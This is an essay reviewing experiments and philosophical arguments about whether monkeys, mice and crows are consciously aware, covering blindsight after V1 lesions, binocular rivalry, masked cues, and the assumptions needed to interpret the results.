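Panagiotaropoulos and his co-authors reply that bored monkeys are unlikely to have the same thoughts about the same stimulus repeatedly, especially when they have never learned to do anything with it. The decoding accuracy supports them. The classifier was right on 86 percent of individual switches, so if it were picking up the monkeys' thoughts about the stimulus, those thoughts would have to follow the percept very closely, and idle thoughts would probably be less regular.

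But Block's objection applies to automatic noticing as well as deliberate reflection. A monkey might automatically register, within a fraction of a second of each change, that the stripes are now moving up. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that researchers could decode people's awareness from prefrontal activity about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared. That seems too early for deliberate reflection, but perhaps not for automatic noticing. If noticing is this fast and reliable, it is hard to say how it differs from seeing. A workspace theorist could reply that a perception becomes conscious by becoming available to the rest of the brain.

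### Switches that nobody notices

Block proposes using rivalry in which the percept changes but the subject doesn't notice, to separate noticing from seeing. He bases this on a 2015 experiment in people by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. Each eye saw a different set of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction. When the two sets had different colours, people noticed when one eye's dots replaced the other's. When the colours were the same, the switch looked like one more change of direction, and people detected it no better than chance. fMRI showed switch-related frontal activity only when the colours differed.

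Block concludes that the frontal activity came from noticing. Brascamp's group checked that rivalry still occurred with dots of one colour by showing the two eyes different numbers of dots. People usually reported a density that matched one eye's display rather than a blend of the two.

Ian Phillips and Jorge Morales object that stimuli people cannot tell apart look the same, so there may have been no change in experience for the frontal cortex to reflect. Block, in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020), answers that the dots in the two displays moved in different directions, and that people saw those directions even though they could not detect the switches between eyes. Panagiotaropoulos and his colleagues think the unnoticed switches were unconscious, and point out that V1 activity alternates similarly in monkeys under general anaesthesia.

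The two sides define a conscious change differently. Brascamp's result counts against the prefrontal theories if an experience can change without the person being able to report the change, but those theories predict the result if a conscious change has to be reportable. Block also accepts that fMRI may have been too coarse to detect differences in the dots' directions, and that electrodes might detect them.

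In the same exchange, Block argues that rivalry involves groups of neurons that suppress one another, so an area that is the basis of the percept should behave differently in rivalry than when the display really changes. The prefrontal neurons that Kapoor recorded behaved much the same in both cases. Panagiotaropoulos and his co-authors reply that the competition could take place in earlier areas, with the prefrontal cortex reflecting its result. Their reply seems stronger, because Logothetis explained the behavior of the temporal neurons in the same way, and Block does not want to exclude the temporal cortex.

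### Is the prefrontal cortex necessary for seeing?

More recent theories have made prefrontal decoding less decisive. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), Block notes that some higher-order theorists no longer expect the prefrontal cortex to hold a copy of what a person sees. It might hold only a pointer to activity in the visual areas, much as a library catalogue gives a book's location but not its text. If so, failing to decode an image from the prefrontal cortex wouldn't refute the theory, and succeeding would support it less than people have supposed.

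The human evidence is mixed. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023) found that prefrontal activity distinguished individual images even when people did not have to respond to them, although they still had to check each one against a target category. Block describes three laboratories that found frontal and parietal activity lasting only a few hundred milliseconds, even though people looked at an image for up to a second and a half and reported seeing it the whole time. Kapoor's classifier, by contrast, detected a fairly stable pattern in the monkeys' prefrontal activity on either side of a switch. The monkeys' gratings were always moving, which might help to sustain the activity.

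The largest direct test compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory, which places the basis of experience towards the back of the brain. The Cogitate consortium used three kinds of brain recording in 256 people and agreed on the criteria with supporters of both theories in advance. Researchers could decode faces and letters from the prefrontal cortex, but not the direction a face was turned. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that the prefrontal cortex also lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Nor did the researchers find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and the consortium did not declare a winner.

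The prefrontal recordings still show only a correlation with the percept, which is their main weakness. Jensen and Ferrante suggest cooling a monkey's prefrontal cortex, or silencing it with drugs, during rivalry. If the alternations slowed down or stopped, the prefrontal cortex would have a role in producing them. If the eyes kept following one direction and then the other, the result would be harder to interpret, because the reflex might continue in a monkey that no longer saw either grating.

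## Do similar dissociations appear in intact monkeys and in other species?

Intact monkeys can locate briefly shown targets that they classify as absent, and barely visible cues mislead them much as they mislead people. Mice that have lost V1 on one side behave somewhat like Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys. Researchers have also found neurons in mice and crows that resemble some of those in the monkey experiments, but did not show that these animals could use information they failed to report.

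### Masked targets

Besides creating a blind field, removing V1 causes cells in the thalamus to die, and the animal then practises for months with a damaged brain. Researchers can avoid these complications with masking, in which an image shown just after a brief target makes the target harder to see.

In the human experiment in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, a tilted line flashed at one of eight positions. The researchers adjusted a mask until each person missed the line about half the time. On every trial, the person indicated where the line had been, judged whether that answer was right, and said whether they had seen the line. They were to answer "unseen" only if they had no perception at all of its position. People still located unseen lines better than chance.

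Andersen, Basile and Hampton (2014), in *Dissociation of visual localization and visual detection in rhesus monkeys*, gave intact monkeys a similar test. Springer's summary, *Monkeys can point to objects they do not report seeing* (2013), describes how five adult males learned two touchscreen tasks with identical objects. In one, they touched whichever of four locations had briefly contained an object. In the other, they pressed one of two buttons to report whether an object had appeared. The monkeys did both tasks very accurately without a mask and less accurately with one, but they could still locate objects at levels of masking where they reported that none had appeared.

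The experiment compared locating with detecting, as the human work did, but like Cowey and Stoerig's it tested them in separate tasks and had no commentary key. Caution could again explain the result. The cautious subject in the earlier worked example said yes to only 31 percent of stimuli, but would correctly locate about 55 percent of them among four places, compared with 25 percent by guessing. The monkeys' results would be stronger evidence if the detection task lowered their sensitivity and not just their willingness to report a target, as Yoshida and Isa found in lesioned monkeys.

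### Cues that point the wrong way

Another approach is to look for a stimulus that has opposite effects depending on whether people notice it. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, describe a task in which people see the word "SPICE" and then have to complete "SPI…" with a different word. If they see "SPICE" clearly, they tend to avoid it and write something like "SPIKE". If it appears too briefly for them to notice, they tend to write "SPICE".

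*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a nonverbal version. A reward was hidden in one of two treasure chests on a screen, and a star first appeared at the other chest. Anyone who learned this rule could always find the reward by choosing the chest without the star. The star was easy to see on some trials, but on others it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a mask replaced it. People who did not know about these brief stars reported no awareness of them.

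The 36 people in this experiment quickly learned to avoid the visible star, but with the brief star they chose correctly less than half the time (p = 0.021). Monkeys also learned to avoid the visible star, but with the brief star they chose correctly on only 43.5 percent of trials and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of attempts. The effect is small. A monkey would get the same score if the star attracted it to the wrong chest on 13 percent of trials and it guessed on the rest.

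Crump and Birch describe an experiment in which the researchers tested four macaques and 145 people and found the same pattern in reaction times. The target always appeared on the side opposite the cue. Both species found the target faster after a 250-millisecond cue, and slower after a 17- or 33-millisecond cue, than after a cue that gave no information about the target's side.

Brief cues give the monkey a weaker signal, which could lower its score towards 50 percent but not below it. A score reliably below 50 percent means that the monkey's brain detected the cue and that the cue influenced its choice in the wrong direction, which would not happen if a single process had only become weaker.

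Two processes could still produce the reversal without any difference in awareness. Even a weak flash might attract attention automatically, while learning to go the opposite way from the flash might require a strong signal. A weak cue would then mislead the monkey and a strong one would help it. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes experiments in which unnoticed cues still attract people's attention, so the first process is plausible. The visible cue also lasted at least seven times as long as the brief one.

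The human experiments provide better evidence against this explanation. Partway through the treasure-chest task, the researchers told some people about the brief stars. Many then reported seeing them and did nearly as well as with the visible stars, although the display had not changed. In another version, people knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse than chance when they did not.

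Experimenters can't tell a monkey to look out for a briefly shown star, so Crump and Birch think the argument depends on the similarity between human and macaque brains. They find the argument persuasive for macaques, but note that the same similarity already makes consciousness in macaques very plausible. The argument would be less persuasive for other species. Even in rats, masked stimuli don't reliably produce the human pattern.

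In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021), Ben-Haim and colleagues call their results "robust support for two distinct awareness modes in nonhuman animals". Robert Hampton, who worked on Andersen's experiment, is less convinced. In *Animal consciousness* he points out that people can learn an artificial grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously, so it is unclear why they should need consciousness "simply to look away from a star". He also objects to the term "double dissociation", which normally requires two manipulations with different effects on two measures. Ben-Haim's group varied only the cue's duration, in one kind of task.

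Crump and Birch suggest varying the cue's duration in small steps. If a monkey's performance changed abruptly at about 50 milliseconds, researchers could check for the same threshold in other tasks that seem to require awareness in people, such as learning to connect two events separated by a gap. Signal strength alone would be a less plausible explanation if many tasks had the same threshold.

### Mice that run past the target

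In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) adapted the monkey blindsight experiments for mice. They call the vision that mice lose after brain damage "conscious vision" and the vision that remains "unconscious vision", but describe both as "putative" because they cannot observe a mouse's experience directly.

The mouse ran on a floating foam ball with its head held still, and its movements took it through a virtual scene on three screens. It earned water by running to the side target when one appeared on the left or right along with the central target, and by running to the central target when that appeared alone. The central target served as an opt-out, like the outlined square in the monkey experiments, because a mouse that sees nothing on either side should choose it.

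The mice chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time on each of these trial types. The researchers then removed V1 on the left side of the brain by suction. Afterwards, when targets appeared on the right and in the centre, the mice mostly ran to the central one and got no water. When the target on the right appeared alone, they ran to it more often than when both appeared, and more often than they ran right on trials with no target.

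Some mice tended to run right whatever was on the screen, so Bhatla and colleagues corrected for this habit:

adjusted accuracy = (*R* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

Here *R* is the proportion of trials with a right target on which the mouse runs right, and *B* is the proportion on which it runs right without that target. *B* is measured on trials with the central target alone when *R* comes from trials with both targets, and on blank trials when *R* comes from trials with only a right target. If a mouse runs right on 30 percent of trials with both targets and on 10 percent with the central target alone, its adjusted accuracy is 20/90, or 22 percent.

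The researchers classified a mouse as blind on the right if its adjusted accuracy was below 50 percent when the central target was present, and 14 of 16 mice met this criterion. They classified a blind mouse's behaviour as blindsight-like if its adjusted accuracy was significantly higher without the central target, which was true of 8 of the 14. They did not correct for testing so many mice, but chance should have produced fewer than one positive result on average. The cut-off for blindness is more questionable, because a mouse could still find almost half the targets on its "blind" side.

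Bhatla and colleagues compare the proportion in mice, 8 of 14, with an estimate that about 60 percent of patients who lack conscious vision after V1 damage have blindsight. That estimate is much higher than Weiskrantz's 1996 estimate. The proportion in mice also depends on the cut-offs, so the close match is partly luck.

### Dim targets and missing opt-outs

A mouse with weak vision on the right might ignore a target there when a more conspicuous one appeared in the centre, but notice it when it appeared alone. To test this, the researchers trained seven intact mice and made the right target fainter until the mice ran to the central one instead. Five mice did so when the right target's opacity was reduced to 6 percent, and the other two at 3 percent.

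When the faint target appeared alone, these mice ran right no more often than on blank trials. The researchers then restored full opacity and removed V1 in six of the same mice. These six again ran to the centre when both targets were present, but they now ran right more often when the right target appeared alone than on blank trials. Making the target faint therefore did not reproduce the effect of the lesion.

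However, the target may have been so faint that the intact mice could hardly detect it. In that case, the comparison was between almost no signal and the weak signal that remained after surgery. A fairer test would use a target that intact mice found, when it appeared alone, about as often as lesioned mice did. If the intact mice still chose it when the central target was also present, weak vision would be a much less likely explanation for the lesioned mice's behavior. Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of visibility under conditions they did not test might reproduce the lesion's effects.

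They also consider visual extinction, an attention problem in which a patient notices something on the affected side when it is alone but misses it when there is something else to see. The mice behaved much like this, but the researchers think extinction is an unlikely explanation because in people it comes from damage outside V1, around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. The lesioned mice also ran towards their blind side more often on blank trials, much as patients with V1 damage search their blind side. Mice with damage to the left superior colliculus, by contrast, had a strong bias to the left. The comparison is good evidence against neglect, in which patients largely ignore one side, but it doesn't directly test for extinction.

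Yoshida and Isa showed their monkeys identical targets in both tasks, but the central target appeared in only one of the two mouse conditions. Bhatla and colleagues agree that further experiments should use the same stimuli to test for conscious vision and blindsight.

A second task allowed a closer comparison with monkeys. Seven mice also learned to find a target in any of four places, two on each side, and could not opt out. After surgery, they found the nearer target on the blind side as accurately as before and the farther one slightly less accurately. Six of the seven were blind by the researchers' measure in the original task, and four of those six did significantly better in the new one. Practice on the blind side did not remove their apparent blindness, which was still present when the researchers retested them on the original task after they had become accurate on the new one.

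### The thalamus and the hippocampus

Removing V1 by suction in mice also killed many cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus. To separate the two kinds of damage, the researchers injected V1 with ibotenic acid, which kills neurons but spares nerve fibres that pass through the area. Far fewer geniculate cells died, and the mice saw almost normally.

The researchers also temporarily silenced brain areas with muscimol and tested the mice about two hours later. The table shows the results for each treatment, all of which were on the left side of the brain.

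| Treatment | Mice | Missed the right target with a central target present | Blindsight-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 removed by suction | 16 | Yes, in 14 | Yes, in 8 of the 14 |
| V1 neurons killed | 9 | Rarely | Not applicable |
| V1 silenced | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus silenced | 5 | Yes | No |
| Hippocampal neurons killed | 6 | No | Not applicable |
| Hippocampus silenced | 5 | Yes | Yes |
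| V1 and hippocampal neurons killed | 7 | Yes, in 5 | Yes, in 2 of the 5 |

Bhatla and colleagues infer that conscious vision normally depends on both V1 and the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory and navigation. They think that if one is permanently damaged, other pathways can compensate within days. When suction also destroys much of the lateral geniculate nucleus, too little signal gets through for them to compensate. They suggest that people with V1 damage may likewise lose conscious vision because the nucleus degenerates, and they found that it was 34 percent smaller on the damaged side in patients.

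The finding about the nucleus is the more secure of the two. The amount of damage there was related to how badly the mice did, and killing V1 neurons while sparing most of the nucleus had little lasting effect. Much of the nucleus also died in Kinoshita's monkeys, so their deficits may not have come from losing V1 alone.

The hippocampal result is more surprising, because people with hippocampal damage do not report going blind. Francis Crick rejected the idea that the hippocampus has a role in conscious vision for this reason. Bhatla and colleagues answer that patients' brains have had time to compensate, and predict that suddenly silencing the hippocampus on one side would make a person lose conscious vision on the opposite side.

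The hippocampus also lies directly between V1 and the lateral geniculate nucleus in the mouse brain, and silencing either of those made the mice blind. The researchers excluded mice in which the drug, muscimol, had visibly spread outside its target. They also argue that leakage does not explain the effect of silencing the hippocampus, because that effect was weaker than the effect of silencing either neighbour. But a small leak might also have a weaker effect, and they accept that it is hard to tell exactly how far muscimol spreads.

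The mice also had to navigate a virtual scene, and the hippocampus is important for navigation. A general navigation problem should have affected both sides, so the one-sided deficit suggests a more specific problem. Still, a task in which the mice licked one of several spouts without running would make it easier to tell a loss of vision from difficulty choosing a route.

### Conflicting images in mouse visual cortex

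No one knows whether rodents experience binocular rivalry. In *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, Bassler, Emming and colleagues (2026) showed mice a different image in each eye. The mice watched passively and did not report what they saw. One eye saw a drifting grating and the other a flashing patchwork of shapes, which in people can hide the grating completely. The researchers measured how neurons in V1 and a neighbouring area responded to the grating with and without the flashing pattern.

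Of 1,004 neurons in eight awake mice, 30 percent responded less when the researchers added the flashing pattern, 13 percent responded more, and 57 percent did not change significantly. The 30 percent is hard to compare with the proportion of about 20 percent in monkey V1, because the monkeys' images stayed the same during rivalry. In the mouse experiment, the added image could affect a neuron whether or not it changed what the mouse saw. The response often fell even when the added image did not conflict with the grating.

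Suppression was also more common among neurons that preferred a grating shown to the eye on their own side of the head (52 percent) than among those that preferred the opposite eye (22 percent). Bassler and colleagues regard this as a difference from monkey V1. They also fitted a standard computer model of rivalry to the mouse data, but the fitted model did not alternate between the images because its inhibition and adaptation were too weak.

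Under anaesthesia, suppression was stronger overall, which fits Bahmani's results in anaesthetised macaques. When the researchers briefly added the flashing pattern during a long presentation of the grating, the neurons' responses in awake mice recovered once the pattern disappeared, but those in anaesthetised mice did not. This recovery could be related to consciousness, but anaesthetic drugs also change how neurons respond in many other ways. The experiment gives no evidence that awake mice stopped seeing the grating and then saw it again.

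### Crows and the missing second measure

In 2020 Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert looked for neurons whose activity tracks a crow's report of whether it saw something. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals, so they have no V1 to remove or compare. Instead, the researchers used squares so faint that the birds sometimes reported them and sometimes did not, so they could compare neural activity between the two reports with the same stimulus.

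In the task Crump and Birch describe, a grey square appeared on half the trials, and after a 2.5-second delay a coloured cue signalled how the crow should respond. After a red cue, the crow had to move its head if the square had appeared and stay still if it had not. After a blue cue, it had to do the opposite. The crow could not know which movement it would need until the cue appeared, so neural activity during the delay could not simply be preparation for that movement.

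Nieder and colleagues recorded from 480 neurons in an area that serves some of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. The activity of one group of neurons varied with the brightness of the square. Another group responded differently to equally bright squares depending on whether the crow went on to report one. The researchers called this second group's activity an "empirical marker of avian consciousness".

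Gutfreund (2024) replies in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* that the neurons could reflect a decision about whether a square had appeared, without the crow experiencing it. The changing rule separates that decision from the movement, but not from awareness. The two crows had also completed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials. Crump and Birch point out that people can stop an action in response to a signal they do not consciously see, and ask whether the crows might have learned to do something similar.

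The delay makes a simple reflex unlikely. In people, connecting events across a gap of this length seems to require awareness, but monkeys without V1 can remember the position of a blind-field target for up to two seconds. If those monkeys have blindsight, retaining information over a delay is not enough to show that a crow was aware of the square.

The crow experiment compares different reports of the same stimulus, but it lacks the second measure that made blindsight informative. The researchers did not test whether a crow that reported no square could still use information about one. They could show the faint square on the left or right and have the crow choose a side after reporting whether the square had appeared. If the crow chose the correct side after reporting no square, that would be a dissociation, although caution about reporting could produce it in crows, as it can in monkeys.

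## What must be assumed to treat these results as evidence about monkey awareness?

A monkey that has lost V1 can locate a light and then classify it as "no light", and many neurons in an intact monkey follow its reports in rivalry. Any conclusion about what these monkeys experience depends on four further premises:

1. People's reports of what they see track what they consciously experience.
2. The monkey's trained response plays the role that a report plays in a person.
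3. Human and macaque visual systems are alike in the respects that matter for conscious experience.
4. Monkeys are conscious at all, so the experiments compare seen with unseen stimuli and not two kinds of unconscious processing.

The human experiments support the premise about reports fairly well, and the monkey experiments give some support to the premises about trained responses and visual systems. But researchers have to assume that monkeys are conscious before they can treat the results as evidence about awareness. The experiments do not test this assumption, though it is reasonable for macaques, mainly because their brains are so similar to human brains.

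### What people's reports can miss

Blindsight research relies on denials, which are harder to trust than positive reports such as "I see a house." Someone who says "I saw nothing" may have had an experience that did not affect the answer.

LeDoux and colleagues describe an extreme case, a patient called P.S. whose surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. He could read with both halves but speak only with the left. When researchers showed the command "stand up" to the right half, he stood up. When they asked why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." He also said he wanted to be a draftsman, while his left hand, which the right half mainly controls, spelled out "race car driver" in Scrabble letters.

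If the right half of P.S.'s brain had experiences of its own, he could not have described them in speech. His case shows that a sincere spoken answer can leave out much of what the speaker's brain has understood. It does not show that G.Y. sees more than he says, because patients with blindsight have not had P.S.'s operation.

The patient T.N., who lost V1 on both sides after two strokes, raises a different problem. According to *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025), he said that he no longer had visual sensations anywhere. Yet he could walk through a room full of obstacles, recognise facial expressions, identify colours and comment unprompted on what was in front of him. In the monkeys' yes-no task, T.N. might well have touched the lights. Researchers relying only on his touches would have concluded that he saw the lights, although he denied having any sensation of them.

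### What the monkey's response is about

Monkeys cannot explicitly deny seeing something, as Sepe and colleagues point out, so researchers define blindness by what the animal fails to do. LeDoux and colleagues write that researchers used commentary keys with both patients and lesioned monkeys, but using them this way assumes that a monkey touching the "no light" square was commenting on its own experience and not just on the screen.

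In everyday life, "Is there a light?" and "Do you see a light?" nearly always get the same answer, but in blindsight the answers can differ. Researchers can train a monkey to answer only the first question. To treat its response as a report of experience, they must assume that the monkey bases its answer on what it sees, because the training cannot guarantee this.

The best evidence that monkeys give the blank response when they do not see a light is that patients with blindsight also gave it when they took the monkeys' test. To infer that a monkey giving this response did not see the light, researchers also need to know how often a subject gives it after seeing a light. Healthy monkeys hardly ever gave it for bright lights, but nobody knows how a monkey would classify a faint or very unfamiliar experience.

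Two later experiments make it less likely that the blank response was specific to one task. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* and in Kato and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys responded with their eyes instead of their hands, and they too treated blind-field stimuli as absent or doubtful more often than their other behaviour would suggest. Takakuwa and colleagues, from the same research group, still call it a "major concern" whether their monkeys' awareness is as impaired as that of patients.

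Researchers have better grounds for treating the monkeys' lever responses as reports in rivalry than in blindsight, because the rivalry monkeys had healthy vision and passed several checks. The remaining doubt is whether the dominant visual signal could have controlled those responses without any conscious experience.

### The appeal to species similarity

*Blindsight in man and monkey* (Stoerig and Cowey, 1997) treats blindness from V1 damage as the same condition in humans and monkeys, characterised by "an absence of any conscious vision". Allen-Hermanson quotes Stoerig and Cowey as describing the monkeys' blank responses as "another incidence of species similarity".

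Stoerig and Cowey rely on the similarity between humans and monkeys to interpret the blank responses. This isn't circular, because the two species are also similar in other ways after losing V1. Both can still locate lights but need them to be brighter, and both lose many of the retinal cells that serve the blind field.

Allen-Hermanson adds evidence from anatomy. In both humans and monkeys, one stream of visual areas runs into the temporal lobe and helps to recognise objects, while another runs into the parietal lobe and helps to guide movement. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale propose that V1 damage disables the recognition stream, but that the movement stream still receives signals through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar. This would explain why patients and monkeys can reach for things they cannot identify.

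Kelly and Mole object that the human brain is much larger than a monkey's relative to body size, and that this might matter for consciousness. Allen-Hermanson replies that Kelly and Mole also rely on comparisons between species, since they use studies of human attention to predict what monkeys will notice. This is a fair criticism of their attention argument, but it does not answer the objection about brain size, because monkeys could attend much as people do and still differ in what they experience.

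Similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism. Allen-Hermanson notes that cats without V1 also behave somewhat like patients with blindsight, although a different pathway seems to support their remaining vision. The anatomical evidence for macaques is therefore important independently of the behavioural evidence.

Which similarities between monkeys and humans matter depends on the theory of consciousness. If activity in the visual cortex is enough for seeing, macaques are a very close match. If seeing also requires the frontal lobes, those must be similar in the relevant way too. LeDoux and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakamura and Mishkin in which monkeys behaved as if blind even though their visual cortex was intact. The researchers had damaged the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and stopped visual signals from reaching those areas on the other side.

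That experiment shows that monkeys need more than the visual cortex to act on what is in front of them. We cannot conclude from it that they also need more to see, because a monkey that saw normally but could not use what it saw would also bump into things.

### Why V1 matters in one experiment and hardly at all in the other

The lesion and rivalry results seem to conflict over V1's role in seeing. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys stopped reporting lights in the blind field after losing V1, which suggests that seeing depends on it. But during rivalry, only about one in five V1 neurons changed its firing with the reported image, which suggests that V1 contributes little to what the monkey sees.

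A lesion shows whether the monkey can still do a task without a brain area, while a recording shows whether the area's activity matches what the monkey reports. An area can be necessary for the task even if its activity doesn't match the reports, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Activity follows the percept | Activity mostly does not follow the percept |
|---|---|---|
| The animal needs the area in order to see | The area may represent what the animal sees | The area may supply signals that later areas use |
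| The animal can see without the area | The area may receive the result from elsewhere | The area probably has little to do with seeing |

V1 seems to belong in the top right cell, along with the lateral geniculate nucleus. The inferior temporal cortex belongs in the top left cell for recognising faces and objects, because its neurons follow the percept and monkeys without it recognise objects badly. These monkeys keep their basic vision, though, so they do not need the inferior temporal cortex to see a light. Researchers still disagree about which row the prefrontal cortex belongs in.

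Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige credit the field with separating the neural correlates of conscious content from its prerequisites and consequences. In those terms, V1 looks mostly like a prerequisite. The difference between the tasks fits this reading. A monkey doing the yes-no task has to report whether there is anything to see, while a monkey in rivalry always has something to see and has to report which image it is. V1 could be important for seeing anything at all without determining which of two images is seen.

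The lesion experiments may also make V1 seem more important than it is. LeDoux and colleagues point out that patients without V1 sometimes have conscious visual experiences. They take this as evidence against the view that vision becomes conscious only when later areas send signals back to V1. The mouse experiments also suggest that damage to the lateral geniculate nucleus causes some of the deficit.

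The comparison gives some support to the premises about trained responses and visual systems. During rivalry, the monkeys' reports changed while most V1 neurons fired as before, so the reports must depend on later processing and not just on the strength of the signal in V1. The same seems to be true of people, whose after-effects show that V1 continues to process stripes that rivalry has hidden from them. However, the comparison does not help decide whether the monkey has any experience, because later processing could be unconscious too.

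### Were the monkeys ever conscious of the lights?

Cowey and Stoerig wanted to learn whether monkeys, like patients, "lose the phenomenal representation" of stimuli that they still respond to. A monkey can lose that representation only if it had one before the operation.

A monkey with no experiences at all could produce the same results as a conscious one. Suppose that strong visual signals reach the part of its brain that controls its report of whether there was a light, while weak signals reach only the part that guides its arm. Before surgery, the monkey would touch every light. After surgery, it would still locate lights in the blind field, but would touch the "no light" square when that option was available. During rivalry, it would pull the lever that matches whichever signal is stronger in the later visual areas.

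LeDoux and colleagues quote Weiskrantz as writing that awareness in monkeys is "easy to accept, but not to prove". Blindsight makes it harder to prove, because if people can respond correctly to things they are not conscious of, a monkey's correct responses do not prove that it is conscious of anything, even in its sighted field.

The most promising argument from the experiments is that the same lesion removes the same response in people and monkeys. In people it also seems to remove an experience, so perhaps it does in monkeys too. This gives some reason to think monkeys are aware, but it depends on how similar the two visual systems are. If they were alike in every respect that matters for experience, it would follow that intact monkeys see consciously, and nobody would need to assume it separately. People who doubt that monkeys are conscious usually doubt that the two systems are that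 similar.

#### Searle and the background of consciousness

The philosopher John Searle raised a related problem about people in 2000. He argued that whatever distinguishes normal sight from blindsight in the brain need not be the key to consciousness, because the patient with blindsight and the person with normal sight are both already conscious. They are awake, they hear and feel things, and they differ only in part of their vision. He concluded that "we cannot investigate consciousness in general" by comparing them.

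Allen-Hermanson disagrees with Searle. He thinks that being conscious in general may be just the sum of conscious seeing, hearing, feeling and so on. Researchers have described counterparts of blindsight in touch, smell and hearing. If every conscious ability has an unconscious counterpart, researchers could explain consciousness one ability at a time. He also accuses Searle of assuming, without evidence, that the separate cases will not have a common explanation.

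Allen-Hermanson's answer is a good reason to continue the research, but every patient in these studies was conscious in other ways, such as seeing the room while unable to feel a touch, or hearing the question while unable to see a light. Some general state of consciousness might therefore be necessary for each ability to become conscious, as Searle supposed. The problem is worse for monkeys, because researchers know that the patients are conscious in other ways but have to assume that the monkeys are.

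#### Carruthers and self-representation

Some higher-order theories imply that the assumption that intact monkeys see consciously is false. In his earlier work, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that a perception is conscious only if it is available to a mental faculty for thinking about the creature's own mental states. A monkey might be able to think "light" but not "I am seeing a light". On this theory, such a monkey's vision would have been unconscious both before and after the operation, and the experiments would compare two kinds of unconscious vision. A higher-order theorist could therefore accept every result from the lesioned monkeys and still deny that the lesions took away any conscious experience.

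Carruthers later gave up this theory, but Bayne and Shea note in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* that some theorists still hold that consciousness requires language or an understanding of minds. The monkey experiments do not test this requirement, since the animals only had to respond to what was on the screen.

Other higher-order theories require much less. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention one in which a simple signal of awareness, varying only in strength, accompanies a far richer representation of the scene. A monkey's brain could produce such a signal without the monkey thinking of itself as seeing. The yes-no task might measure this signal, because the monkey has to decide whether anything was there. Doubts about whether monkeys can think about their own minds therefore count against the assumption only under the more demanding theories.

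#### Humphrey and the bullfrog

Humphrey, who worked with Helen, distinguishes sentience, which means having sensations with a felt quality, from "cognitive consciousness", which means having information available for decisions. He thinks only mammals and birds are sentient. Intact macaques are therefore sentient on his view, while frogs, bees and octopuses are conscious only in the cognitive sense.

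One of his reasons is that sensations depend on feedback loops in the brain, which work better when nerves are fast. Nerve signals speed up by about 5 percent for each degree Celsius, so warming a brain from 15 to 37 degrees makes them nearly three times as fast. He also looks for signs that an animal has a sense of self, such as seeking out sensations for their own sake. He calls parts of this account speculative, and the step from faster nerves to felt sensations is the most speculative part.

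He uses blindsight as a model for most animal minds. He compares Helen reaching for a peanut with a bullfrog catching an ant. He says both rely on the old visual pathway through the midbrain, Helen because she had lost V1 and the frog because it never had one. He assumes that it felt like nothing for Helen to see the peanut, and concludes that it feels like nothing for the frog to see the ant.

This comparison uses what the monkey experiments were supposed to find out as a premise about frogs. It also overstates how similar Helen's brain was to a frog's. In lesioned monkeys, signals that bypass V1 still reach many other visual areas of the cortex, and frogs have no comparable areas. And even if a monkey loses visual experience when V1 is gone, an animal whose brain evolved to work without V1 may still have visual experience.

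Humphrey now thinks Helen may have been conscious of objects in the cognitive sense. In his old films, she pauses in front of an obstacle and leans left, then right, before going left. In another clip, she stares at a peanut just out of reach, prepares to stretch out her arm, then holds back. He takes this as a sign that she was choosing between alternatives. He suggests that most patients deny seeing because they still have normal vision on one side, which dominates the weaker information from the other. Helen and T.N. had no sighted side.

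If he is right, Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys may have given blank responses partly because they still had a sighted field. Researchers could test this by giving the yes-no task to monkeys without V1 in either hemisphere. If those monkeys touched the lights, the blank response would be weaker evidence of how losing V1 affects awareness. But on Humphrey's view, touching the lights would not show that the monkeys had any sensation of them.

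### Extending tests from people to monkeys

Researchers cannot check a test of monkey awareness against a known answer. The natural-kind strategy, which Bayne and Shea defend, is a way to make progress without one. It treats consciousness as having an underlying nature that scientists could discover, even though they start with only rough signs of it.

Bayne and Shea's example is hepatitis. Doctors at first diagnosed it from signs such as jaundice and fever. Investigators then noticed that the cases fell into groups. One form spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and was linked to blood transfusions. They looked for the causes of these patterns and found different viruses. Tests for the viruses could then correct diagnoses based on symptoms.

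The signs of consciousness include verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour and some kinds of learning. Researchers would find out which signs come and go together, look for a mechanism that explains why, and use that mechanism to decide which signs to trust. Bayne and Shea prefer this to validating new tests only against reports, because such tests could never show that a report was wrong. They also prefer it to relying on a single theory of consciousness, because a test based on one would be as controversial as the theory.

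*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) proposes first trying tests on healthy, awake adults, whom nearly everyone accepts as conscious. Researchers would then extend these to similar groups, and later to more distant ones, revising the tests as they go. Revision is necessary because a test that rarely gives false positives in one population may often give them in another.

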